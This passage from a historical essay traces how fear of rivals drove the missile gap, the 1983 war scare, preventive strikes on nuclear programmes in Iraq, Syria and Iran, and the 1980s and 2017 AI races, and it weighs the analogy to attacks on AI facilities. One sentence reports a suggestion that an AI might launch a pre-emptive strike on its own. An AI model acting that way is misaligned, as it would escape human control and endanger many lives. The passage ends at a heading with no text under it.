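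Some evidence already cast doubt on the missile gap. In August 1959 a panel of outside experts found that the Soviet Union had carried out 25 test launches in all, fewer than the 30 to 40 it had expected, and concluded that there was no crash programme. Early in 1960 an interagency group reviewed about 95 suspected launch locations and could confirm only the test range. Two CIA analysts, Edward Proctor and Roland Inlow, estimated from the American programme that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers, but nobody had seen signs of work on that scale. The Air Force replied that the search must have missed the signs.

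The Air Force wanted more missiles and bombers, and Bird and Bird point out in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that the most exaggerated estimates came from the service most likely to benefit from them. In the next estimate, the Army and Navy expected about 50 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, while the Air Force expected about 200. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence but estimated the ICBM force more accurately than the Americans, so the American error came at least partly from assumptions. The charge of threat inflation is fair against the Air Force, which raised its forecasts later in 1960 while everybody else was lowering theirs.

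In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, deliberately made matters worse by announcing that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs. The CIA accepted the claim as fact. Khrushchev was trying to force the Western powers out of Berlin at the time, so he had an obvious reason to exaggerate.

Democrats made the gap an issue against Eisenhower's Republican administration. Senators Stuart Symington, Henry Jackson, Lyndon Johnson and John Kennedy supported Air Force officers who were challenging the defence budget. Eisenhower's secretary of defence had testified in 1959 that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. In January 1960 his successor denied that there was a gap, because analysts were now estimating what the Soviets intended to build instead of what they could build. The Admiralty had used the older method in 1909,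 when it inferred Germany's battleships from Krupp's capacity. Johnson called a hearing to find out why the method had changed. Kennedy campaigned on the gap that autumn, and he could cite the government's own forecasts.

Eisenhower doubted the gap but could not disprove it. At the height of the controversy he had suspended flights by the U-2, a high-altitude reconnaissance aircraft, for sixteen months because of Soviet protests about spy planes and his own hopes for arms control. In August 1960 the first fully successful reconnaissance satellite returned more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. Satellite photographs of the suspected sites over the following year showed hardly any missiles. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev had been bluffing. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25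 launchers, which meant that the missile gap favoured the United States. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) described the new estimate as better supported than any before it.

The programmes continued. Bird and Bird count about a dozen strategic weapons that the government had started or accelerated after Sputnik. In February 1961 Kennedy's secretary of defence, Robert McNamara, told reporters that he saw no gap, but the following month Kennedy asked Congress for ten more missile submarines and the capacity to build Minuteman ICBMs twice as fast. The United States ended up with 41 missile submarines and 1,000 Minuteman missiles, a number McNamara settled on well after the September estimate. The fear had been sincere, but the weapons also had supporters who would have backed them without it.

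### The road to Cuba

In October 1961 McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, announced in a speech that the United States could do as much damage after absorbing a Soviet attack as the Soviet Union could do by striking first. The speech publicly exposed Khrushchev's bluff about Soviet missile strength. The following spring Khrushchev decided to put medium- and intermediate-range missiles in Cuba. The plan provided for 40 launchers there. He had 38 ICBM launchers at home, so the deployment would have roughly doubled the number of land-based missile launchers that could hit the United States.

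Historians disagree about his reasons. Raymond Garthoff, a former State Department official who wrote a history of the crisis, stresses the strategic imbalance that Gilpatric had exposed. *One Hell of a Gamble*, by Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali (1997), gives more weight to Khrushchev's fear that the Americans would invade Cuba, which they had tried to do through exiles at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. Khrushchev claimed both motives in his memoirs.

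The missile gap scare could have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis in two ways. It led the United States to build missiles faster, which widened the American lead, though Eisenhower's existing plans would probably have produced a lead anyway. It also put American missiles on the Soviet border. In December 1957, two months after Sputnik, the NATO allies agreed to accept medium-range missiles in Europe until American ICBMs were ready, and fifteen Jupiter missiles went to Turkey. Khrushchev often complained about them, and Kennedy secretly promised to remove them as part of the settlement.

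Of the cases so far, this one comes closest to showing every step from a mistaken fear to the danger of war. Influential Americans believed in the missile gap, the belief changed what they built, and the Soviet government saw the result. The remaining dispute is over how much the American build-up, as opposed to Cuba's weakness, drove Khrushchev's decision to put missiles there. By bluffing about Soviet strength, he had also encouraged the fear that produced many of the American missiles he was trying to match. By mid-1964 American analysts estimated that the Soviet Union had more than 200 ICBM launchers, nearly all for newer models that Soviet engineers had begun to develop before the gap closed.

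### Soviet fears in the early 1980s

Twenty years later, Soviet leaders worried about falling behind. In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet security service, began an intelligence programme called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Officers abroad were to report signs that the West was preparing a surprise strike, such as lights burning late in government offices. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, said that he and his colleagues did not believe in the danger. They still sent the reports Moscow had asked for, and Moscow took them as confirmation.

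The Soviet Union worried about several American technologies. Pershing II missiles, due in West Germany from late 1983, might destroy command posts in the western Soviet Union within minutes. The general in charge of Soviet missile defence later compared them to a cocked pistol at Moscow's temple. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for a missile shield. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, accused him of trying to disarm the Soviet Union. No shield could stop thousands of warheads arriving together, but one might stop the few that survived an American first strike. Soviet planners could therefore see a defensive system as preparation for an attack.

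American forces also provoked the Soviets on purpose. According to an account on the website of the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, 40 American warships approached the Kamchatka peninsula in April 1983, and navy aircraft simulated a bombing run over a military site 20 miles inside Soviet territory. The operations "were calculated to induce paranoia and they did," according to an official history by the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications.

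Soviet leaders may have feared a future American advantage more than an imminent attack. In July 1981 Andropov, then head of the KGB, told the chief of East German intelligence that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one. He said they wanted superiority so that they could declare checkmate without fighting. Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, found the record of this conversation in the East German archives. In January 1984 Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on Reagan's staff, reached much the same conclusion. He thought Soviet leaders were not very nervous about an immediate clash but were "very nervous" about a decisive shift in military power five to ten years ahead. Fearon's model describes this fear of a future peace on the rival's terms.

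### Able Archer 83

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, its yearly rehearsal of the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert. The evidence for this comes largely from a memorandum that Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, then the US Air Force's senior intelligence officer in Europe, wrote on his retirement in 1989. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the episode quotes it at length. On 5 November Perroots read that fighter-bomber regiments in East Germany had orders to arm one squadron each, perhaps 108 aircraft in total, and keep them ready to take off within 30 minutes. His analysts suspected that one squadron was loading a kind of weapon it had never carried.

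Perroots's commander asked him whether to raise the alert level of American aircraft, and he advised against it for lack of evidence. He did not learn until December that the Soviet alert had included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons", and in 1989 he wrote that he was no longer sure what he would have advised if he had known. Gordievsky later reported that KGB analysts had predicted that a Western attack would begin from the stage of alert that the exercise was simulating, a prediction that a real American alert would have matched.

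In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, concluded after more than 75 interviews that the exercise might have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". The board criticised two 1984 intelligence estimates that had confidently dismissed the Soviet statements as propaganda. It thought the analysts had assumed that because Americans knew they would not start a war, the Soviet government knew it too. British ministers had made the same mistake about German fears in 1904. A confidential Soviet General Staff article of February 1984 described NATO's exercises the previous year as hard to tell apart from preparations for large-scale aggression (National Security Archive, 2025).

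Miles rejects the idea of a near miss. Using Soviet, East German and Czechoslovak records, he argues that RYaN was still a research project in 1983 and that nobody would have started a war on the basis of it. Warsaw Pact observers knew the exercise from previous years and watched it calmly. In *When the world's at stake* (War on the Rocks, 2021), he insists that only Eastern archives can settle what Eastern leaders thought. In its reply to Perroots, the CIA likewise noted that no other Soviet strategic forces had gone on alert. Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, agrees with Miles that there was no crisis and suggests that an incident in September 1983 is more revealing. A Soviet satellite reported an American missile launch, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. Soviet officers may have distrusted their warning system because they thought an American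 attack unlikely.

Even the dates of the exercise are uncertain. Perroots wrote that it began on 3 November, but the Soviet alert was already in force the evening before. A letter reprinted in the National Security Archive's *Able Archer 83 less frightening than many have claimed* (2017) cites an American after-action report to dispute the usual dates of 2 to 11 November. If the exercise started after 2 November, the Soviets cannot have issued the first alert orders in reaction to its main phase. They may have been reacting to the messages that preceded it, which, as a British report noted in 1984, simulated a move through each stage of alert for the first time.

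Miles has the better evidence of what Soviet leaders intended, since the advisory board relied on Western sources and on a defector who knew nothing of the air alert. But Miles's records do not explain away the armed aircraft. The more plausible danger was that officers on both sides, none of whom wanted war, would respond to each other's precautions. That did not happen in 1983, partly because Perroots knew too little to be alarmed.

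### Fear of the weapon as a motive for restraint

The same people often feared both a rival's lead in nuclear weapons and the weapons themselves. Fear of a rival's lead made them build weapons and at times consider attacking. They also negotiated because they feared the weapons, but negotiation seldom succeeded while one side was far ahead.

The earliest attempt at international control of nuclear technology was the Baruch Plan, which the United States put to the United Nations in 1946. Under the plan, an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activity. Hatz (2025) reviews studies of the plan in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* and cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They contrast the plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which the superpowers negotiated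 once each could destroy the other.

Within a year of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, Moscow and Washington had set up a direct communications link and, with Britain, signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. When the Chinese government accused Khrushchev of cowardice, his government replied that the atomic bomb "does not respect the class principle," according to the encyclopedia entry *Arms Control*. The bomb would kill communists and capitalists alike, so they had a common interest in avoiding nuclear war. But both superpowers kept looking for weapons and strategies that would end their own vulnerability.

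Reagan also wanted such an escape, and he sought it through SDI. In October 1983 he watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". On 18 November, a week after Able Archer, he wrote that the Soviets were so paranoid about being attacked that someone ought to tell them, without being soft on them, that nobody in Washington intended to attack. In January 1984 he gave a conciliatory speech on relations with Moscow. That June he read a CIA memorandum on Soviet behaviour and, according to the National Security Archive, called the events "really scary".

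Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, gave conflicting accounts of whether this changed policy. In a 1988 interview, reproduced in the State Department's note, he said that Reagan had always planned to build up American strength in his first term and negotiate in his second. He also said that Reagan thought the Soviets were either irrational or pretending, and saw no reason to let their fear influence him. Years later McFarlane recalled that Reagan had read Gordievsky's reports with "genuine anxiety". Reagan's diary supports the later account of his feelings, but it does not show that he would have refused to negotiate without them. Torigian, drawing on a book by Miles, concludes that Reagan's belief in a war scare was one reason he sought steadier relations. If Miles is right about Able Archer, Reagan became more careful partly because he overestimated the danger.

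Soviet fear of SDI had less helpful effects. Pavel Podvig (2017), in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, concludes from Soviet documents that the programme complicated arms control and did not stop the Soviet Union from developing new missiles. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, came close to agreeing on enormous cuts, but Gorbachev insisted on confining SDI to the laboratory and Reagan refused. By the following February, Gorbachev's advisers had persuaded him that the Soviet Union could counter a shield cheaply, and he stopped demanding limits on SDI as a condition of a treaty on medium-range missiles. The treaty, which the two leaders signed in December 1987, eliminated the Pershing IIs and the Soviet missiles that NATO had deployed them to counter.

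## Attacks on nuclear programmes, 1981 to 2026

No American president acted on General Groves's proposal to destroy a rival's nuclear plants, but since 1980 governments have bombed nuclear sites in Iraq, Iran and Syria. These attacks are the closest precedent for a strike on a rival's AI project, because most of the attackers wanted to stop another state from getting a capability they feared.

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium, which forms in reactor fuel, or highly enriched uranium. Enrichment, usually done in fast-spinning centrifuges, raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 from under 1% in natural uranium to about 4% for power stations or 90% for weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, inspects civilian sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. These checks are called safeguards.

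### Which programmes states attacked

In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear sites or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. The table groups the main ones and adds the attack on Iran in 2025.

| Date | Attacker | Target | During a wider war? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1942–44 | Allies | Heavy water plant in German-occupied Norway | Yes | Repeated interruptions |
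| 1980 | Iran | Osirak reactor, Iraq | Yes | Minor damage |
| 1981 | Israel | Osirak reactor, Iraq | No | Reactor destroyed |
| 1984–88 | Iraq | Bushehr power plant, Iran | Yes | Varying damage |
| 1991 | United States | Many sites in Iraq | Yes | Heavy damage, but some sites missed |
| 1993 | United States | Enrichment plant, Iraq | No | Enrichment work sharply reduced |
| 1998 | United States and Britain | Machine-tool plant, Iraq | No | Only one relevant site attacked |
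| 2007 | Israel | Al Kibar reactor, Syria | No | Reactor destroyed |
| 2025 | Israel and United States | Enrichment plants and other sites, Iran | No | Enrichment plants destroyed or badly damaged |

Governments also considered attacks that they never carried out. Before China's first nuclear test in 1964, the Kennedy administration discussed sending Taiwanese saboteurs and using tactical nuclear weapons. In the 1980s Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister, approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant and cancelled it at the last minute. During the 1994 crisis over North Korea's reactor, American officials "were prepared to risk a war to stop it", according to William Perry, who was then defence secretary.

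Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected the instances from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. Serious consideration included, for example, a leader or cabinet-level official arguing for a strike in private. They found that three factors made these instances more likely: past violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic government in the target, and divergent foreign policy interests. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers.

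The coefficient for past conflict is 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8. An effect of zero is unlikely, but the true effect could be much smaller or larger than the estimate. In 2020 Fox and colleagues reran the analysis with Fuhrmann and Kreps's data and code and got the same coefficient, but they did not check whether the result would hold under other reasonable choices of method.

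Iraq was the attacker or the target in every attack the table lists between 1945 and 2000, so the findings about autocracies and past conflict depend heavily on one country. Plans that were never carried out are known only where archives have opened or officials have talked. Most importantly for AI, the study covers only targets without nuclear weapons, so its finding about retaliation concerns conventional retaliation. Even that finding fits some of the cases poorly. Fuhrmann writes that the United States did not bomb China and North Korea partly because officials thought the military consequences would be too severe, and that Indian officials feared international condemnation. Officials may usually be willing to discuss an attack despite such risks, but often decide against carrying it out because of them.

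Sobek, Foster and Robison later found that the closer a state came to having nuclear weapons, the more likely others were to attack it. In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, Bas and Coe (2016) model a state that has imperfect information about a rival's nuclear programme. The state attacks when a bomb seems imminent, so it sometimes attacks by mistake and sometimes waits too long. They report that the historical evidence fits this pattern, contrary to previous studies.

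Another model, in *Unfair Fights*, implies that preventive conflict is more likely when the declining state starts out much stronger than its rival than when the two are nearly equal, the case scholars had long thought especially dangerous. One reason is that strong states expect to lose little by fighting. In the numerical example based on Fearon's and Powell's work, reducing what the attacker expects to lose by fighting from 0.1 to 0.02 of the stake lowers the confidence it needs in its forecast from about 61% to about 36%.

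Leaders also reacted differently to the same danger. Rachel Whitlark's *Nuclear Beliefs* (2017) contrasts Kennedy, who was deeply afraid of a Chinese bomb, with Lyndon Johnson, who feared it less and decided in September 1964 against an unprovoked American strike. China was by then closer to a bomb than it had been under Kennedy. The contrast is some of the best evidence that fear has an effect separate from the shift in power, though Johnson also had a State Department study that expected a Chinese bomb to change less than Kennedy had thought.

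### Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started up. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Menachem Begin, the Israeli prime minister, said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs and that Israel would have been lost. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

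Begin had reason to fear Saddam's intentions. *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (Brands and Palkki 2011) uses captured Iraqi records to show that Saddam hoped a nuclear weapon would let Arab armies fight Israel without facing nuclear attack. The danger that the reactor itself posed is less clear. The reactor was under IAEA safeguards, French technicians would have been working there, and Iraq had limited means of extracting plutonium.

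In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the raid made matters worse. Before it, Iraq had no dedicated weapons programme but was drifting towards the ability to build a bomb. Afterwards Saddam released a leading physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention and had him run a secret effort to enrich uranium. The Iraqis chose methods they could develop at home and hide. By 1991 thousands of people were working on the project, and Western governments knew little about it.

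Defenders of the raid reply that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, thanked the general who had commanded Israel's air force in 1981 for making his job easier. Both sides may be partly right, since the raid ended the plutonium route and the secret enrichment effort was slow. It is still unclear whether Saddam would have started that effort without the raid. Brands and Palkki's evidence suggests that he wanted a bomb, while Braut-Hegghammer's suggests that the raid gave the project urgency and money.

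### The war over weapons Iraq did not have

Inspectors who entered Iraq after the Gulf War found a far larger nuclear programme than American intelligence had suspected, and dismantled it. Analysts who had underestimated Iraq once were reluctant to do so again. In October 2002, after four years without inspections, American intelligence agencies told their government in a National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. UN inspectors returned that November. After the invasion in March 2003, an American-led team called the Iraq Survey Group searched the country.

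| Subject | Intelligence estimate, October 2002 | UN inspectors, by March 2003 | Iraq Survey Group, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear programme | Restarted; a bomb probably within the decade | No sign of a revival | Ended in 1991; no organised restart |
| Imported aluminium tubes | For centrifuges, most agencies thought | Probably for rockets | Probably for rockets |
| Chemical weapons | Probably 100 to 500 tons of agent | No stocks found, but questions open | A few old munitions |
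| Mobile biological laboratories | Iraq had them | No evidence found | None found |

The estimate recorded dissent from the State Department's intelligence bureau, which did not see a compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a full nuclear weapons programme, and from the Energy Department's experts, who doubted that the tubes were for centrifuges. Politicians did not mention these doubts. Cheney, by then vice president, had already said in August 2002 that there was "no doubt" that Saddam had weapons of mass destruction. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their pre-war judgements on these weapons, but it found no sign that political pressure had changed those judgements. The analysts' error was sincere, but officials exaggerated the threat by presenting it as certain. The charge of exaggeration is strongest for March 2003, when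 inspectors had visited hundreds of sites and found almost nothing.

The fear was not the only motive for the invasion, because removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998. Some scholars also see the invasion as a rational gamble. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that a state which cannot tell whether a much weaker rival is arming may attack even on a modest suspicion. That fits the result in *Unfair Fights*, but the calculation depends on the expected losses from war, which American officials badly underestimated. The war and its aftermath killed more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians and some 4,500 American troops.

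### Stuxnet

Governments have often preferred measures short of open war against nuclear programmes. *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation* describes sabotage, cyberattacks, assassinations and limited strikes as a "third option", used when diplomacy is not working and war seems unwise. Two political scientists writing for Georgia Tech have collected nearly 100 cases from 1944 to 2025 in which states targeted nuclear scientists.

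The best-known cyberattack on a nuclear programme is Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in June 2010. It spread through Windows computers until it reached the industrial controllers that ran centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. It sped the centrifuges up from their normal 1,064 revolutions per second to 1,410, later slowed them almost to a stop, and hid the changes from the operators. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly a tenth of those at the plant. Neither the United States nor Israel has admitted responsibility, but detailed press reports attribute the worm to both.

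Iran replaced the machines, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. American officials later blamed Iran for cyberattacks on American banks and on Saudi Arabia's state oil company, but no war followed. According to the journalist David Sanger, the Americans had also wanted to persuade Israel that it did not need to bomb Iran. If so, even a short delay was useful because it left time for the negotiations that produced the 2015 agreement limiting Iran's enrichment to 3.67%.

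President Donald Trump withdrew from that agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits. In April 2021 an explosion that Iran blamed on Israel cut the power at Natanz. Two days later Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%, a level it had never reached.

### Iran in 2025 and 2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared that Iran was violating its safeguards obligations, and that night Israel attacked. The Israeli military called its operation "preemptive", as The Loop's *How can we protect nuclear facilities?* notes, but the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, came closer to a preventive justification when he said that Iran could have a bomb within a year or even a few months. American intelligence had judged in March that Iran was not building one. Israel was therefore acting on a forecast of what Iran would do with its uranium, which makes the nuclear part of the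 operation preventive. The forecast had some basis, because Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said could yield as many as ten bombs if Iran chose to build them.

On 22 June the United States bombed the nuclear sites at Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow, where the enrichment plant is deep inside a mountain. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel, killing about 30 people, and attacked an American base in Qatar after giving warning. Iranian authorities counted about 1,000 dead in Iran. A ceasefire began on 24 June.

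Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's main nuclear sites. Within days, the press obtained an early American intelligence assessment. It found that the strikes had not destroyed the programme and had delayed it by months, according to Castelli's *Europe, Nuclear Risks, and the Politics of Restraint*, which cites the BBC. In July the Pentagon estimated the delay at up to two years. A delay is hard to measure when nobody outside Iran knows where the uranium is. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, then agreed in September to let inspectors into undamaged sites. According to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile of near-weapons grade*, Iran stopped carrying out the agreement after the UN restored sanctions later that month.

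On 27 February 2026, the IAEA said it could not tell whether Iran had stopped enriching uranium (Los Angeles Times, *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*, 2026). Satellite images showed vehicles at the tunnels in Isfahan where Iran stored enriched material. American and Iranian negotiators had met in Geneva on 26 February without reaching a deal. On 28 February, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again with hundreds of air strikes, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

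Financial Express' *Where is Iran's enriched uranium?* reports that both attackers cited destroying the nuclear programme as a key objective. American officials also spoke of regime change, Iranian missiles and the killing of protesters, so it is hard to say how much fear of the nuclear programme contributed. The 2025 strikes had damaged the plants and led Iran to shut inspectors out, so when Trump said in February 2026 that Iran had restarted its programme, no inspector could confirm or deny it.

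Iran retaliated far more widely than in 2025. It attacked Israel, American bases and Gulf states, struck commercial data centres, and blocked the Strait of Hormuz, which caused a worldwide fuel crisis. A ceasefire in April and a memorandum in June did not end the conflict, which was still unresolved in late November. By then the war had cost the United States an estimated $48.3 billion in military spending.

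Bombers had apparently hit the same nuclear sites again, according to ICIP, a Catalan peace research institute. Yet in November Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) described another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran had declared in 2025 but never let anyone inspect. The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) adds that the IAEA did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Mehr News Agency's *IAEA issues new report on Iran's nuclear program* notes that Trump has repeatedly claimed the 2025 strikes destroyed the enriched uranium. JNS's *IAEA 'can't provide any information' on Tehran's enriched uranium* reports that he has also demanded that Iran hand it over.

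### Whether the attacks bought time

Syria is the best example for defenders of preventive strikes. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor at al Kibar that Syria was secretly building with North Korean help. President George W. Bush had refused to bomb it, expecting "severe blowback", but there was little. Israel did not publicly acknowledge the strike for more than ten years, which made it easier for the Syrian government not to retaliate. Syria bulldozed the remains and is not known to have built another reactor. Islamic State captured the surrounding region in 2014, during Syria's civil war, and might have captured a reactor if Israel had not destroyed it.

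In a follow-up article in 2011, Kreps and Fuhrmann examined 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 and concluded that peacetime strikes delayed the target's programme only modestly. Wartime strikes delayed it less because attackers often missed or did not know where to aim. The successful strikes came well before the target was close to a bomb, when they were hardest to justify under international law. If Bas and Coe are right that attackers tend to wait, many will strike when it does the least good. Dan Reiter, in *Preventive War and Its Alternatives* (2006), is more negative and recommends relying mainly on diplomacy and deterrence.

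Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each depended on a single reactor built with foreign help. Fuhrmann warned years before the 2025 strikes that Iran would be harder to set back because it had several important sites. As of late November 2026, Iran had not tested a bomb and the enrichment plants that inspectors knew best were out of action, so supporters can fairly say the strikes gained time. But an essay in Global Security Review argues that attacks reduce a country's ability to build a bomb while increasing its desire for one, and Iran's new leaders have more reason than Khamenei did to think they need one. The Soufan Center (2025), a security research group, worries that other nuclear powers will cite the strikes as a precedent.

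### How far the comparison with AI holds

Proposals to strike AI facilities mostly concern the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons. No state has launched a peacetime attack on the nuclear programme of a nuclear-armed rival. The Soviet Union considered attacking China's programme during their 1969 border conflict but did not do so. Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991, but this was during a war, and the missiles missed. The finding that retaliation does not deter attackers therefore gives little guidance about an attack on an American or Chinese data centre. However, all three risk factors that Fuhrmann and Kreps identified apply to an American attack on China: the two countries fought each other in Korea, their interests diverge and China's government is highly autocratic.

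Attackers could usually identify the main nuclear sites, although they missed several in Iraq in 1991 and may not know of every site in Iran. Large data centres are also easy to find, but most also do ordinary commercial work, so an attacker might not know which one to hit. A developer can also copy a finished model to another site, which Iran cannot do with its uranium. Iraq's response to the Osirak attack suggests that a state whose project survives may continue it in secret, and Iran's response suggests that it may also expel the inspectors who could have reassured its rivals.

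Nuclear programmes also have a known endpoint. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium and calculate how many bombs it could make, and negotiators can write an enrichment limit such as 3.67% into an agreement. Even so, governments disagreed about what Iraq and Iran intended, and were wrong about what Iraq had. Nobody has a comparable measure of how close an AI project is to a decisive strategic advantage. A government afraid of such a project could not easily tell when it was running out of time, and its rival would not know what limit to accept to avoid an attack.

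## Artificial intelligence as a national race, 1982 to 2024

Outsiders have had no measure of progress in foreign AI programmes, so they have judged them largely by their announced goals. A Japanese programme was the first to cause alarm abroad, and it set off a rivalry between allies. A Chinese programme was the next, and by 2022 it had led the United States to cut off China's supply of a key technology.

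### The Fifth Generation

In April 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry opened an institute in Tokyo to build a "fifth generation" of computers within ten years. Many Americans credited the ministry with Japan's success in cars and memory chips. The new computers were meant to reason from stored knowledge, translate languages and hold conversations. The planners measured speed in logical inferences, each a single step from premises to a conclusion. Computers of the time performed perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 a second, and the project aimed for between 100 million and a billion.

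In 1983 the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*. They warned that Japan could dominate the world's computer industry and called for a national centre to compete with it. Feigenbaum had co-founded companies that sold AI software. Commentators compared the Japanese announcement to Sputnik.

That October the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, published a plan called Strategic Computing. In it, DARPA proposed spending $600 million over five years and promised a driverless vehicle for the army, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help the navy manage battles. In *Strategic Computing* (2002), the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman put DARPA's extra spending over ten years at $1 billion. They trace the programme largely to Robert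 Kahn, the head of DARPA's computing office, who had wanted something like it before the alarm about Japan. The alarm helped him get the money from Congress, although DARPA intended the machines for a war with the Soviet Union.

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility objected in 1984 that the plan would tempt commanders to trust unreliable programs. DARPA had suggested that a defence against nuclear missiles would have to react so fast that it would depend almost entirely on machines. The group's objection was an early fear of losing control of AI, though its worry was that the machines would not be intelligent enough.

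Both programmes missed their main goals. The Japanese government spent about $400 million on its project. American accounts in 1983 had expected the project to cost about $850 million, with companies paying part. By its end in 1992, the project had produced fast parallel computers that few companies wanted, because ordinary computers had improved sooner than the planners expected. The ministry offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners. In the United States, DARPA's computing office cut its AI funding sharply after a change of leadership in 1987. The American programme's driverless vehicle could follow a test road near Denver only slowly, but the programme did help American companies develop parallel computers.

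Relations between the two allies worsened in the 1980s, but mostly over memory chips. In 1987 Fujitsu gave up a bid for the American chipmaker Fairchild after two members of Reagan's cabinet objected, and Reagan put 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese electronics. The following year Congress gave the president power to block foreign takeovers that threatened national security. Later presidents used this power against Chinese buyers.

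Some writers did discuss military consequences. In 1989 the Japanese politician Shintaro Ishihara wrote that Japan could upset the balance between the superpowers by selling its chips to the Soviet Union instead of the United States. An American book published in 1991 predicted another war with Japan. But Japan relied on American troops for its defence and had no nuclear weapons, so a larger share of the computer market would not have made it much more likely to win a war. In Fearon's model, the stake was shifting without a comparable shift in the power to fight over it. Americans' mistake about the Fifth Generation therefore did them little harm.

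### China's plan and the first talk of war

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Chinese officers studied the match for lessons about command in war, according to *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) by Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military. She found that they were also reacting to the Pentagon's plan, announced in 2014, to use robotics and other new technology to offset Chinese and Russian strength.

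In July 2017 China's State Council, its cabinet, published a "New Generation AI Development Plan". Its goals were for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. By 2030 China's core AI industry was to be worth a trillion yuan, about $150 billion at the time. The plan also called for AI in military command, simulation and equipment, and for laws and ethical standards. The government would presumably have set much higher economic targets if it had expected AGI to transform the world economy.

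American technology and defence circles noticed this plan at once, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing to China back to it. The defence contractor Booz Allen and a Washington think tank gave an early warning in a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, describing a contest at least as consequential as the space race.

On 1 September 2017 the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, told schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world". In a less quoted part of the speech, he added that he would not want anyone to have a monopoly and that Russia would share its knowledge. Three days later Elon Musk, who had co-founded the AI company OpenAI, wrote on Twitter, without giving evidence, that national competition for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. He then suggested, also without evidence,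 that an AI might start the war itself if it decided that a pre-emptive strike was the most likely way to win.

Researchers soon examined his worry more carefully. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, assessed the risks of talking about a race and of running one, including careless work on safety and a greater danger of conflict. They accepted that the talk had some basis, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced ambitious goals.

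### The commission and the chip controls

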